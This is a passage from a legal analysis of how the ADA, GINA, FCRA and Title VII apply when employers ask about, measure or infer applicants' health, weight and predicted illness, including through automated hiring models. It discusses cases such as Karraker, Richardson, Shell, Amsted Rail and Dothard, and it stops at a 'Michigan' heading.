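The opposing argument relies on the few answers that may reveal a disability. An adult height of four feet strongly suggests a condition that restricts growth. A very high weight may result from a disability, or may be one itself, depending on how a court treats obesity. The question's wording also matters. An employer that asks "Is your BMI 40 or more?" can't argue that the question has many innocent answers, because everyone who says yes has severe obesity. A box for weight in pounds is easier to defend, at least if the employer has some use for the number other than predicting illness.

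Weighing applicants is riskier for an employer than asking their weight. Several of the eight factors count against treating a weighing on a bathroom scale in a personnel office as a medical examination, since it is not invasive and nobody needs medical training to read the result. But another factor is whether the employer is trying to learn about the applicant's health. A roofing company that weighs applicants because its ladders have a 300-pound limit is not, but a company that weighs them to forecast sick leave is, because it uses weight only as a sign of health. If a nurse weighs the applicant in a clinic, more of the factors indicate a medical examination.

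An employer that already has an applicant's height and weight can calculate their BMI without asking anything else. Whether that calculation is itself an inquiry is part of the larger question of whether inferring information about an applicant counts as an inquiry.

### Getting the information from someone else

An employer may not ask a third party anything it may not ask the applicant. The EEOC's examples of third parties include friends, relatives, former employers, state agencies and services that sell information about workers' compensation claims. A recruiter may therefore ask a former employer how many days the applicant missed, but not how many of them were sick days.

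The rule also applies when current workers apply for new jobs at the same company. In a 2001 letter, the EEOC advised that a worker who has to apply for a transfer counts as an applicant (EEOC, 2001). For example, a supervisor in Philadelphia who knows that a mail clerk has a bad back may not tell the person in Cleveland who is considering the clerk for a job there. An employer that used the clerk's medical file to calculate an automated score for the Cleveland job would pass on the same information in another form.

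The rules on attendance records are less clear. The 1995 guidance treats documents about a worker's diagnosis or symptoms as confidential medical information, but not a bare note that someone took sick leave. An employer may therefore already have an internal candidate's sick-day count, which it could not request from an outside applicant. If it rejects the internal candidate because of that count, she may still have a claim under the ADA's limits on employment decisions.

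The Fair Credit Reporting Act also limits what data companies may give employers. It covers consumer reports, the files that companies compile on people for purposes such as lending and hiring. A company may give an employer a report containing medical information only if the information is relevant to the employment decision and the applicant has given specific written consent that describes how the employer will use it. The Act defines medical information as coming from a health care provider or the person concerned, so it may not cover a data broker's guess based on shopping records. Consent under the Act does not override the ADA, so an employer that ordered a report on an applicant's diagnoses before an offer would still be asking a third party a forbidden question.

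Family history falls under a third law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA). With narrow exceptions, GINA bars employers from requesting, requiring or buying genetic information about applicants and employees, including information about diseases in their relatives. The ban still applies after a conditional offer, when an employer may ask a recruit about her own diabetes but not her mother's. Because diagnosis codes can record family history, an employer that obtained a recruit's full coded record after an offer could comply with the ADA and still violate GINA.

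### Voluntary disclosure

The 1995 guidance allows an employer to invite applicants to identify themselves as disabled for an affirmative action programme, which aims to recruit or promote more disabled people. The employer must tell applicants that answering is voluntary, that their answers are confidential and that refusing will not count against them. It must keep the answers on a separate form and may use them only to benefit disabled people.

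Until 2026, companies with federal contracts had to make this invitation. The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) ended the requirement with its *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act*. The rule appeared on August 21, 2026, took effect on September 21, and eliminated the standard disclosure form, according to the law firm Littler's *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*. In the rule, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*, the agency argued that the old requirement made contractors ask questions "that the ADA explicitly forbids".

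According to Proskauer, another law firm, OFCCP reads the ADA as regulating the employer's act of asking, so it makes no difference that the applicant may decline to answer. The EEOC is less strict. Its 1995 guidance permits voluntary invitations, and the Appendix to its ADA regulations states that they do not restrict invitations that section 503 requires. An employer that still wants to use such a form now faces two federal agencies that read the ADA differently. If it stops using the form, it loses one of the few lawful ways to learn whether its screen rejects disabled applicants more often than others.

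### Is it an inquiry to infer a condition?

So far an employer has had to ask someone for health information or take a measurement. A model might use only lawful data, such as a résumé and the answers to a timed test, and still give low scores to people who are likely to be ill. The EEOC has withdrawn its 2022 document on hiring software and the ADA, so the best guide is a line of cases on personality tests.

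The central case is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Three brothers who worked for Rent-A-Center, a furniture and appliance rental chain, had to take nine tests to be eligible for promotion. The tests included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). The MMPI has scales for traits such as depression, paranoia and mania, and clinicians can use high scores in diagnosing psychiatric disorders. Some questions were about symptoms, such as hearing voices. The company combined all the results and refused to consider anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" for promotion.

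Rent-A-Center argued that it was measuring personality. No psychologist interpreted the answers, and the trial court accepted that the company had used a vocational scoring method instead of a clinical one. The company also suggested that someone might score high for depression after losing his keys that morning. The judges asked why an employer would want to deny someone a promotion because he had lost his keys.

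The Seventh Circuit held that the MMPI was a medical examination however Rent-A-Center scored it, because the test was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and its use hurt the job prospects of people with a mental disability. Someone with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale, and that score could keep them from getting a promotion even if nobody diagnosed them. Both sides had agreed to treat the promotion tests as pre-employment tests, so the court did not have to decide whether the stricter rule for applicants applied. Rent-A-Center chose not to argue that the test was job-related and consistent with business necessity.

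*The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008), a law-review post from MTTLR, describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over tests based on the MMPI, and sides with the Seventh. The Sixth Circuit drew on *Karraker* in *Kroll*, a 2012 case about an employee whose employer had ordered psychological counselling. According to Littler, the court considered whether a test is likely to reveal information about a disability that could become a basis for discrimination, and did not treat the employer's intent as decisive.

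An applicant could use these cases against a model that infers illness. If the employer trained it to predict sick leave, its purpose is to find people who are likely to be ill, whatever the employer calls the score. Its effect may also resemble that of the paranoia scale. In the invented workforce described earlier, a model without the illness column still rejected 50% of ill applicants and only 6.4% of the others. The EEOC's rule on third parties also supports the applicant, because it prevents employers from indirectly getting information they may not ask for. If inference were always lawful, a vendor could replace the question about sick days with a predicted number of sick days. As before the ADA, applicants would then be unable to tell whether they had been rejected because of a hidden disability.

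An employer has good replies. The statute refers to inquiries "of a job applicant", and an employer that runs a model on a résumé asks the applicant nothing. The Karrakers, by contrast, answered hundreds of questions, some about psychiatric symptoms. Clinicians use the MMPI to help with diagnosis, while an attendance model may never produce anything a doctor would recognise as a diagnosis. OFCCP's recent emphasis on the act of asking also helps the employer, although OFCCP was explaining why voluntary questions are unlawful and was not considering inference.

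Most of the EEOC's eight factors also favour the employer. No health professional gives or interprets the test, it involves no blood sample or medical equipment, and the applicant may take it at home. The test's design and the employer's purpose remain in dispute. But *Karraker* shows that a test can be medical even when nobody with clinical training interprets it, so an employer can't win just because most factors favour it.

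The employer's best argument is that if every test that correlates with disability counted as a medical examination, employers could hardly test anyone before an offer, since the pre-offer ban has no exception for job-related tests. Almost every hiring test is harder for people with some disability, so the results carry some information about who has one. Arthritis in the hands, for example, can lower a typing score. Congress dealt with such tests in another part of the ADA, which forbids selection criteria that screen out disabled people unless the employer can justify them. A judge might well decide that this provision, rather than the pre-offer ban, governs inferences about disability.

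A court could avoid this problem by looking at what the employer built the model to predict. Software that estimates an applicant's BMI from a photograph, or the probability that the applicant has depression, produces information about health and little else. It fits the EEOC's definition of a medical examination well, and an employer would struggle to distinguish it from the MMPI. A model trained on total absences, with no medical data, is much closer to the question about days absent that the EEOC permits. Applicants would have a weak claim that using it was a medical examination, even if it harmed applicants who were ill.

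A model trained on sick leave is the hardest case. It forecasts attendance, but the only absences it was trained on were due to illness. An applicant could plausibly base a claim on *Karraker*, though the employer would have a plausible defence in the text of the statute. The employer's records could decide the case, since a training table with a column headed "hours of sick leave" or a sales presentation that promises a healthier workforce would be good evidence of what the model was for.

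### Who can sue, and for what harm

In at least several federal circuits, an applicant doesn't need a disability to challenge an unlawful question. The Tenth Circuit reasoned in *Griffin v. Steeltek* (1998) that it would make little sense to require people to prove they were disabled to stop an employer from asking whether they were. In *Karraker*, the Seventh Circuit decided that the MMPI was a medical examination without considering whether any of the brothers had a mental illness.

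Until recently it was less clear what a person without a disability could recover. In *Nawara v. Cook County* (2025), a correctional officer in Illinois had heated arguments with his superior and other staff. The sheriff's office ordered him to take a fitness-for-duty examination and sign forms releasing his medical records. He refused for months and was on unpaid leave from late April to late September 2017, during which he worked other jobs. A jury found that the sheriff had violated the ADA's rule on examining employees but awarded no damages. The trial judge then refused back pay because Nawara had never claimed to be disabled.

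The Seventh Circuit reversed that refusal on April 1, 2025. The ADA uses the remedies in Title VII, which rules out back pay if the employer acted for any reason other than discrimination. But under section 12112(d)(1), the ban on disability discrimination "shall include" medical examinations and inquiries. The court concluded that an unlawful examination is itself discrimination on the basis of disability, whether or not the person has a disability. HR Dive (2025) reported that on December 15, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

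Nawara was an employee, so the court applied the rule for employees in section 12112(d)(4). But it relied on section 12112(d)(1), which also introduces the rule for applicants. A rejected applicant in the same three states therefore has a strong argument for back pay, although a court elsewhere could disagree.

The applicant would still have to show that the violation caused a loss. Suppose an employer unlawfully asks everyone about sick days and rejects those who report more than ten. A man with no disability who missed twelve days with flu and a broken wrist has lost a job because of the question, so he has a claim for lost pay. A woman who answered "none" and got the job has no lost wages to recover. An applicant who lacked a licence that the job required would have trouble showing that the question caused the loss, because the employer would have rejected them anyway.

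Delay can also defeat a claim. Steven Karraker brought a separate claim over a promotion. He had 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC, but the only position that interested him had gone to someone else in March 1999, more than two years before he filed. The brothers also lost a privacy claim because they couldn't show that the company had made their test results public. By the time of the appeal, they could pursue only their employer, because the trial court had already entered judgment for the firm that supplied the test, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

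These requirements make inference harder to challenge than a direct question. An applicant who sees a box for sick days on a form can take a screenshot and file a charge. If a model lowers an applicant's score for a gap between jobs, the applicant sees only a rejection and may not learn within 300 days that the employer trained the model on sick leave.

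## When is rejection for obesity or predicted illness disability discrimination?

A rejected applicant may be able to challenge the decision itself even if the employer never asked a forbidden question. The ADA bars employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating "on the basis of disability". In several circuits an applicant can challenge an unlawful question without having a disability, but a claim about the decision depends on how the statute defines disability. Applicants rejected for their weight or their risk of illness have often lost because courts found that they did not meet that definition, before any court decided whether the employer's prediction was sound.

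### Three ways to have a disability

An applicant has a disability under the ADA in any of three situations:

- The applicant has an actual disability, which is a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as walking or breathing.
- The applicant has a record of such an impairment. This can protect someone who has recovered from cancer.
- The employer regards the applicant as having an impairment.

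For a "regarded as" claim, the employer must have acted because of an impairment that the applicant has or that the employer believes the applicant has. The impairment need not limit the applicant, but it can't be both transitory and minor. For example, a healthy man can sue if an employer rejects him because it wrongly thinks he has epilepsy. The EEOC (2023) made a similar argument in a brief about the railway Union Pacific, which had restricted the work of an employee, Sanders, because of a perceived heart condition.

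The applicant must also be qualified, meaning able to do the essential parts of the job with or without a reasonable accommodation, and must show that the disability caused the rejection.

### Screen-out claims and the employer's defences

An applicant who thinks the employer rejected her because of her disability can claim disparate treatment. In a screen-out claim, she instead challenges the test or criterion that excluded her, whatever the employer intended. The EEOC gives the example of a fitness test that requires applicants to run a mile in ten minutes. An employer may use this test before making an offer, because it is not a medical examination. But if the test excludes someone because of a disability, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

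The ADA's screen-out rule, section 12112(b)(6), covers criteria that exclude a single disabled person as well as those that exclude a group. An applicant can therefore rely on it without group pass rates, which the four-fifths test uses and few disabled applicants could get. But she needs to know which criterion excluded her, and that is hard to find out when a score combines dozens of predictors.

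An employer that rejects someone for safety reasons has to prove that the person is a direct threat. This means a significant risk of substantial harm to the person or to others that no reasonable accommodation would reduce to an acceptable level. A slightly increased risk is not enough. Courts consider how long the risk will last, how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how soon it could happen. The employer must assess the person's present ability to do the job safely, using current medical knowledge or the best objective evidence available.

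The direct-threat defence is little use to an employer that rejects people for predicted absence, because a worker at home with a bad back costs the employer money but endangers nobody. The employer would have to rely on business necessity, and could fairly argue that every job requires attendance. However, in the appendix to its ADA regulations, the EEOC advises against judging whether people are qualified by speculating that they may become unable to work in future or may raise insurance or workers' compensation costs. Judge Gilbert quoted this advice in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Amsted Rail Co.* (2017), a case about predicting injuries. A forecast of sick leave is open to the same criticism, especially if most of the people it flags would have attended well.

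### What changes after a conditional offer

Once an employer has made a conditional job offer, it may ask questions that it could not ask earlier. The EEOC lists past sick leave, workers' compensation claims, illnesses and general health among the permitted subjects. The employer may also require a medical examination. Neither the questions nor the examination need relate to the job, so a company that has offered someone an accounting job could lawfully weigh her and ask whether she has knee problems.

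After asking everyone entering that job category the same questions, the employer can follow up with some people, for instance by arranging back examinations for those who report a back injury. If it rejects someone because of a disability that the answers reveal, it must justify the decision as it would for any other screen-out claim. If it can't, the rejection is unlawful even though the employer collected the diagnosis lawfully.

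The employer must keep the answers in separate medical files, even for people it doesn't hire. Hiring decision-makers may see the answers if they need to, and so may certain others, such as first-aid staff and officials checking compliance. The EEOC's list of exceptions does not include software development, so an employer that sent recruits' medical answers to a vendor to train a general hiring model would struggle to show that an exception applied.

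A job offer is real only if the employer has first evaluated the available non-medical information, but the EEOC allows for practical obstacles. For example, if an applicant doesn't want her current employer contacted until she has an offer, the new employer can check that reference afterwards.

This rule creates a problem for a model that combines work history and diagnoses in one score. The employer can't use the model before an offer, because the model needs medical data. Using the model after the offer means evaluating a work history that the employer could have evaluated earlier, and a rejected recruit could argue that the offer was never real. She also couldn't tell whether she was rejected for her health or her work history, which is the confusion Congress wanted to prevent. An employer that insisted on using both kinds of data would be safer with a separate model for each stage.

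### Whether obesity is an impairment

Much of the American case law on obesity and hiring involves one freight railway, BNSF, which measured applicants' BMI after making conditional offers. Melvin Morriss applied to be a machinist and reported that he was 5 feet 10 inches tall and weighed 270 pounds, according to Law and the Workplace's *Eighth Circuit holds that obesity...* (2016). Those figures give a BMI of 38.7. Quimbee's case summary, *Morriss v. BNSF Railway Co.*, reports that the company's doctors examined him twice and recorded BMIs of 40.9 and 40.4. BNSF turned him down because his BMI was over 40.

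In *Morriss v. BNSF Railway Co.* (2016), the Eighth Circuit ruled for the company. It held that obesity is an impairment under the ADA only if it results from an underlying physiological disorder or condition, and Morriss had no evidence that his did.

The Seventh Circuit adopted the same rule in *Richardson v. Chicago Transit Authority* (2019). Mark Richardson, a Chicago bus driver, weighed 566 pounds in 2009. The court put the threshold for extreme obesity at 315 pounds for someone of his height. If that threshold corresponds to a BMI of 40, his BMI was about 72. The authority's bus seats were not designed for drivers over 400 pounds, but instead of rejecting heavier drivers automatically, it tested their driving on six types of bus. One of Richardson's two examiners concluded that he could drive all six safely, but both reported problems, such as pressing the accelerator and the brake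 at the same time. The authority decided that it was unsafe for him to drive and later ended his employment.

The court relied on the EEOC's regulation, which defines a physical impairment as a physiological disorder or condition, a disfigurement or an anatomical loss that affects a body system. Richardson argued that Congress had broadened the law in 2008. The court replied that Congress had changed how severely an impairment must limit someone, but not the definition of impairment.

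The parties also disagreed about a sentence in the EEOC's guidance, under which weight is not an impairment if it is within the normal range and does not result from a physiological disorder. Richardson argued that weight is therefore an impairment if it is outside the normal range or results from a physiological disorder. The court thought it more natural to read the sentence as requiring both.

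| Weight | Result of a physiological disorder? | Impairment on Richardson's reading? | Impairment on the court's reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the normal range | No | No | No |
| Within the normal range | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside the normal range | No | Yes | No |
| Outside the normal range | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Richardson's reading is more logical up to a point, because a description with two conditions no longer fits once either of them fails. The Montana Supreme Court read the sentence the same way in *Feit*, a 2012 case under state law. But the sentence only describes what is not an impairment. Weight that falls outside the description must still meet the regulation's definition of an impairment, so his reading is not enough to win him the case. The court in Richardson's case also objected that his reading would treat anyone slightly above the normal weight range as having an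 impairment.

Medical organisations supporting Richardson argued that obesity is itself a disease, as the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization have recognised. The court answered that the ADA is not a public health statute, and that this argument would give an impairment to everyone with obesity, as many as 39.8% of American adults. Recognising so many impairments would have a limited effect, since an employer would be liable only if it rejected a qualified person because of obesity and couldn't justify doing so.

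The Second and Sixth Circuits had already reached the same result as the Eighth, though a few district courts had disagreed and the Ninth Circuit had left the question open. Even in the Seventh Circuit, an applicant with the right medical evidence might win. In *Cook v. Rhode Island*, a 1993 Rehabilitation Act case, the First Circuit upheld a verdict for a woman whose expert testified that morbid obesity is a disorder of the metabolism and of the signals that suppress appetite. Richardson had no such expert, so the Seventh Circuit did not decide whether such testimony would be enough.

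Richardson's "regarded as" claim failed too. He had to show that the authority believed a physiological disorder had caused his weight, and nobody there seemed to have considered the cause. This requirement makes a BMI cut-off easier to defend than a medical opinion. A manager who rejects an applicant because she thinks a thyroid disorder caused his weight regards him as having an impairment, but one who sees only that his BMI is above the limit probably does not.

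### Washington's different answer

Casey Taylor's case had similar facts to Morriss's, but the Washington Supreme Court decided it under state law. BNSF offered Taylor a job as an electronic technician in 2007, and a physical examination found that he met the job's minimum physical demands. The height and weight he reported gave a BMI of 39.2. The company measured him as an inch shorter and six pounds heavier, which gave a BMI of 41.3. As in Morriss's case, only the company's measurements put the applicant's BMI above 40.

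BNSF offered to reconsider if Taylor paid for a sleep study, blood tests and an exercise test. He was unemployed and uninsured, and he expected the tests to cost at least a few thousand dollars. Otherwise, he would have to lose 10% of his weight and keep it off for six months.

In *Taylor v. Burlington Northern Railroad Holdings* (2019), the court held that obesity is always an impairment under Washington's anti-discrimination law. That law's definition of impairment also includes a "physiological disorder, or condition", so the two courts reached opposite results from nearly the same words. Chief Justice Fairhurst relied on medical evidence that obesity is itself a disease and needs no separate cause. She compared it to diabetes, which is still a disorder even though doctors diagnose it simply by measuring blood sugar. The state legislature had also rejected an earlier ruling that tied the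 state definition to the ADA's, so the court saw no reason to follow the federal cases.

Under *Taylor*, an employer breaks Washington law if it refuses to hire someone because it perceives them as obese, when they can properly do the job. The court noted that not everyone above a given ratio of weight to height has obesity, but a muscular applicant rejected because the employer perceived him as obese wouldn't have to prove that he was.

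### Rejection for an illness the applicant doesn't have

An absence model may also reject people for illnesses they don't have. The leading case on this is *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway Company* (2019). Ronald Shell had worked at a Chicago rail yard for 33 years as a groundsman, driver and crane operator. When BNSF took over the yard's operations in 2010, he had to apply for a new job there that combined the three roles. He described his health as very good and reported no medical conditions. The company's examination found that his BMI was 47.5.

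BNSF didn't hire anyone with a BMI of 40 or more for safety-sensitive jobs, because it feared that they might develop sleep apnoea, diabetes or heart disease and suddenly lose consciousness while operating heavy equipment. It told Shell that it could reconsider him if he lost at least 10% of his weight and kept it off for six months. But a 10% loss would have left him at 298 pounds with a BMI of 42.7, still over the limit. Likewise, BNSF had told Taylor that it hired nobody with a BMI over 35, but a 10% loss would have brought his down only to 37.2.

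Shell couldn't rely on his obesity, because the Seventh Circuit had decided *Richardson* four months earlier. He relied instead on the three illnesses BNSF feared he would develop, all of which are impairments. But he had none of them, and the company's chief medical officer declared that he hadn't believed Shell had any. Shell argued that BNSF had treated him as if he were already ill.

Judge Scudder rejected this argument because of the statute's wording. The ADA protects someone "regarded as having" an impairment, and "having" refers to the present. This protection also applies only if the employer acted because of "an actual or perceived" impairment, and an impairment that doesn't yet exist is neither actual nor perceived.

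The EEOC supported Shell with an example from its compliance manual. In it, an employer withdraws a job offer after learning that a healthy recruit has a genetic susceptibility to colon cancer. The employer is worried about productivity, insurance costs and attendance, so the example closely resembles an absence forecast. The manual treats the recruit as disabled. The court found this inconsistent with the text of the ADA and with other EEOC guidance, under which a predisposition to illness is not an impairment. (GINA now covers the genetic information in this example, but it wouldn't cover a prediction from BMI.)

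The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether BNSF's policy was justified, because Shell had no disability under the ADA and so the company didn't need a defence. The trial court had found too little evidence that class III obesity, a BMI of 40 or more, posed risks great enough to make the policy necessary.

Six weeks earlier, the Eleventh Circuit had reached the same conclusion in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. STME, LLC* (2019), a case that did not involve weight. Kimberly Lowe, a massage therapist, planned to visit her sister in Ghana in 2014, during an Ebola epidemic in nearby countries. Ghana had no confirmed cases, but an owner of the business feared that she would bring the virus back to Tampa and fired her when she refused to cancel the trip. Judge Hull wrote that the ADA covers current, past and perceived disabilities but not a possible future one.

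In a concurring opinion, Judge Jordan wrote that the owner's alleged conduct was the kind of stereotyping the ADA was meant to prevent, and that the EEOC's interpretation made good policy sense. This suggests that the gap comes from the statute's wording more than from any judgment that such rejections are fair. Judge Jordan named two trial-court decisions that supported the EEOC's interpretation, *Amsted Rail* and the ruling for Shell. The Seventh Circuit reversed the Shell ruling the next month.

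### Nerve tests as a prediction of injury

Of these cases, *Amsted Rail* is the closest to the use of an automated risk score. The company makes steel castings for railcars in Granite City, Illinois. It hired chippers, who finish the castings with hammers and grinders. The work can cause carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve disorder of the wrist and hand, and the company was worried about compensation claims. In 2010 and 2011, a medical contractor tested how well a nerve in each recruit's hand conducted signals.

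The company put anyone with an abnormal result on "medical hold", whatever else the examination found. To get off it, recruits had to pay for a fuller test, which cost an estimated $600 to $880 without insurance, and get a normal result. The company rejected 39 people this way. Five of them provided medical information indicating that they did not have carpal tunnel syndrome, but the company still wouldn't hire them.

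Amsted argued that people with abnormal results were three to four times as likely to develop the syndrome as people with normal ones. The EEOC answered that fewer than 20% of people with abnormal results would develop it, and fewer than 4% according to a study by its expert. Both could be right, because Amsted was comparing the two groups' risks and the EEOC was giving the risk for one group. If 4% of people with abnormal results and 1% of people with normal results develop the syndrome, the first group has four times the risk, but 96 of every 100 people the company rejects for abnormal results would not have developed it.

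Absence models have the same weakness. In the Finnish hospital study described earlier, most of the people flagged by either the BMI cut-off or the full model had no long absence. An employer may defend its screen by citing the increase in risk, but a court assessing an individual will also want to know how likely the harm is.

Judge Gilbert ruled against Amsted on most of the claims. The EEOC said he found it unlawful to disqualify applicants based on a nerve test without assessing each person's ability to do the job safely. Two of the 39 applicants lost their claims because they had told the Social Security Administration that they were already too disabled to work. HR Dive reported that Amsted later agreed to pay $4.4 million.

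Amsted had argued that it relied in good faith on its doctor. The judge accepted that employers may generally rely on a medical opinion, but held that they can't avoid responsibility for a decision by handing it over to someone else. Amsted had accepted the doctor's holds without question, and the doctor had applied a general belief about the test instead of assessing each person. The same reasoning could apply to an employer that rejects everyone below a vendor's cut-off without asking how the vendor set it. Although a model's score uses the applicant's own data, it describes the outcomes of other people with similar data and doesn't assess what this applicant can do.

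### Whether *Amsted Rail* survives *Shell*

Part of Judge Gilbert's reasoning conflicts with *Shell*, which binds his court. Amsted rejected Montrell Ingram, despite his normal nerve test, because he had needed surgery for carpal tunnel syndrome a few years earlier. The judge held that Amsted regarded him as disabled, even though it believed he was healthy at the time and feared only a recurrence. After *Shell*, that fear would not be enough. Ingram might still succeed by showing that he had a record of disability, but he would have to prove that the earlier condition had substantially limited a major life activity. The judge did not need to decide whether he had such a record.

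The position of the applicants with abnormal tests is less clear. Amsted did not dispute that it regarded them as disabled, so the judge did not have to decide the point. An employer today would probably dispute it. But Amsted's doctor testified both that such people were on the verge of the syndrome and that they "probably already have" it. *Shell* excludes a future impairment, as in the first statement, but not a present one, as in the second.

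A vendor's model could produce three different reports on an applicant from the same data, and the wording could similarly decide her case. If the report gives her a 70% chance of having depression and the employer rejects her for that reason, she can argue that the employer regarded her as having it now. If it gives a 70% chance that she will develop depression within two years, *Shell* supports the employer's position. If it predicts only 60 hours of absence, the employer may not have thought about any impairment at all.

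### What the ban on asking adds

Whether an applicant can challenge a score under the ADA therefore depends on their health at the time. The table assumes that a court follows *Richardson* and *Shell*.

| Rejected applicant | Can the applicant claim to have a disability? |
|---|---|
| Has diabetes that substantially limits a major life activity | Yes, an actual disability |
| Has recovered from cancer, and the employer counts the old diagnosis against her | Yes, if the cancer substantially limited a major life activity |
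| Is healthy, but the employer takes the score to mean that he has heart disease | Yes, under "regarded as" |
| Is healthy, with a high BMI and a predicted risk of diabetes | No, unless a physiological disorder caused the high BMI or the employer believed that one did |

The ban on medical questions before an offer also protects applicants without a disability. If an employer asks everyone about past illnesses in the application form and rejects the healthy applicant in the last row because of a predicted risk, he can therefore challenge the question. Under the Seventh Circuit's 2025 decision in *Nawara*, he also has a strong argument for back pay if the question caused his rejection.

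The ban doesn't protect an applicant after a real offer. Morriss, Taylor and Shell all had conditional offers when BNSF examined them, so the company was entitled to measure their BMI. An employer could likewise make its offers, then collect every recruit's sick-leave history, weight and diagnoses and run a model on them. Under *Shell*, healthy recruits whose offers were withdrawn because of a high predicted risk would have no disability claim. But the employer would first have to evaluate everyone's non-medical qualifications and make real offers, which makes this an expensive way to screen many applicants.

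Claims by disabled recruits can limit the practice further. Suppose a model flags 30 of 200 recruits, and 18 of those 30 have a disability now while the other 12 are only at risk of one. The 18 can bring screen-out claims, and the employer must then show that the score is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it can't, it will probably have to stop using the score, which would also protect healthy recruits in future. But the 12 can't bring that claim themselves, and the employer could settle with the 18, or exempt them from the score, and continue to reject recruits who are only at risk.

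An employer could also predict illness before an offer without using any health data, for instance by training a model on total absences and applying it to applicants' work histories. An applicant who is already disabled could still bring a screen-out claim if the model excluded her because of her disability. A healthy applicant marked down as likely to fall ill would have to persuade a court that the inference itself was a medical inquiry or examination. If the court disagreed, neither the ADA's limits on what employers may ask nor its limits on how they may decide would protect him.

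## Where are height and weight protected in their own right?

A healthy applicant rejected for being heavy usually has no disability claim under federal law, but two other kinds of law may help. Title VII restricts height and weight rules that exclude one sex, race or national origin more than another. Michigan, New York City and a few other places list height and weight in their discrimination laws, so an applicant there doesn't have to show that a rule harms any particular group.

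### Alabama's prison guards

The leading case under Title VII is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Dianne Rawlinson, a 22-year-old graduate in correctional psychology, applied to be a prison guard in Alabama. State law required guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Rawlinson was exactly 5 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 110 pounds, according to the SPLC, the legal organisation that brought her case. Alabama rejected her because she was below the minimum weight.

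The trial court used national figures for adults aged 18 to 79 to work out whom the two minimums would exclude. The impact ratios in the last column are calculated from the court's percentages.

| Minimum | Women excluded | Men excluded | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of 5 feet 2 inches | 33.29% | 1.28% | 0.68 |
| Weight of 120 pounds | 22.29% | 2.35% | 0.796 |
| Both together | 41.13% | "less than 1%" | about 0.6 |

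The last figure for men must be wrong. The weight minimum alone excluded 2.35% of them, and adding a height minimum can't lower that share. The Supreme Court noted the error in a footnote, put the true figure between 2.35% and 3.63%, and said the error made no difference to the case. The impact ratio is about 0.6 with any of these figures.

Alabama objected that Rawlinson had no statistics on the people who actually applied for guard jobs. The Court answered that a woman who knows she is too short or too light may not apply, so the applicants would not represent everyone the rule excludes. It also saw no reason to think people in Alabama differed much in size from other Americans. Justice White dissented, partly because he doubted the national figures were enough.

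The state then had to justify the minimums. It argued that guards need strength and that bigger people are stronger, but it gave the trial court no evidence linking height and weight to the strength the job required. The Court said Alabama could adopt and validate a test that measured strength directly. The state law also allowed exceptions to the minimums, but nobody told applicants about them and the prison board had never asked for one.

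Justice Rehnquist agreed with the result only because Alabama had argued so little. He thought that better evidence could justify such minimums in another case, and that the state might have argued that guards need to look strong. A strength test can't replace a size rule with that purpose. An employer that uses BMI to forecast absence can't make this argument, because it cares about BMI only as a predictor.

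Rawlinson won only part of her case. During the lawsuit, the prison board adopted a rule that barred women from jobs in close contact with inmates in the men's maximum-security prisons, which left about a quarter of all guard jobs open to them. The Supreme Court upheld that rule because the prisons were exceptionally violent.

### How the EEOC applies the case

The EEOC explains *Dothard* to its investigators in *CM-621 Height & Weight Requirements*, a section of its compliance manual. The section cites no decision later than 1982, but it was still on the agency's website in August 2026. It extends the case's reasoning to national origin, because minimum heights also exclude many Hispanic and some Asian applicants. In one example, a city bus company requires drivers to be at least 5 feet 7 inches tall so that they can see the road and reach the controls. Women and Chinese applicants challenge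 the rule and win, because the company could install adjustable seats.

The EEOC accepts national statistics for the same two reasons the Court does. It makes an exception for groups whose average height or weight varies by region, such as a Native American tribe whose members are shorter than other Native Americans.

Investigators must also test a height or weight rule separately from the overall hiring process. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 95 men and 60 women meet the height rule, and the employer then hires 30 of each. Men and women are hired at equal rates, but the impact ratio at the height step is 0.63, and the 40 women who failed that step never reached an interview. The EEOC reads *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 Supreme Court decision, as confirming that equal overall hiring rates are no defence.

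Challenges to maximum weights were less successful in court. In *Cox v. Delta Air Lines* (1976), a flight attendant suspended for being overweight argued that the airline's limits affected more women than men. The court ruled that she would lose even if this were true, because people can change their weight. The EEOC tells investigators to close charges like hers without further investigation, while preserving the person's right to sue.

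*Cox* is hard to reconcile with *Dothard*. Rawlinson needed to gain only ten pounds, and the Supreme Court didn't ask whether she could. It relied on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which it had struck down a requirement for a high school diploma even though people can earn diplomas. The EEOC answers that weighing less than men is a trait of women as a group, while being overweight is not. But the Court's test in *Dothard* was whether a rule selects people in a discriminatory pattern, and a maximum weight can also do that.

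The EEOC left open a claim based on race. It had rejected earlier claims by Black and Hispanic women because the women had no statistics showing that their groups weighed more. Such statistics now exist for Black adults, and on the federal survey figures a BMI cut-off of 30 would probably fail the four-fifths test for race but pass it for sex. A race claim against that cut-off would therefore have much stronger statistical support than a sex claim. However, a court that followed *Cox* could still reject it, and the future of disparate-impact law is uncertain.

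Treating people of the same size differently raises a separate problem. The manual cites a trucking company that enforced its height and weight rules against Black applicants but made exceptions for white ones, and an airline that imposed weight limits only on jobs held entirely by women. Courts found both practices unlawful, but some courts have let airlines set different maximum weights for men and women of the same height, reasoning that their bodies differ. A model that uses both sex and BMI as predictors could learn to penalise a high BMI only in women. An applicant could compare this with the airline that limited weight only in all-female jobs, while the employer would cite the cases that allowed different limits.

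### Michigan

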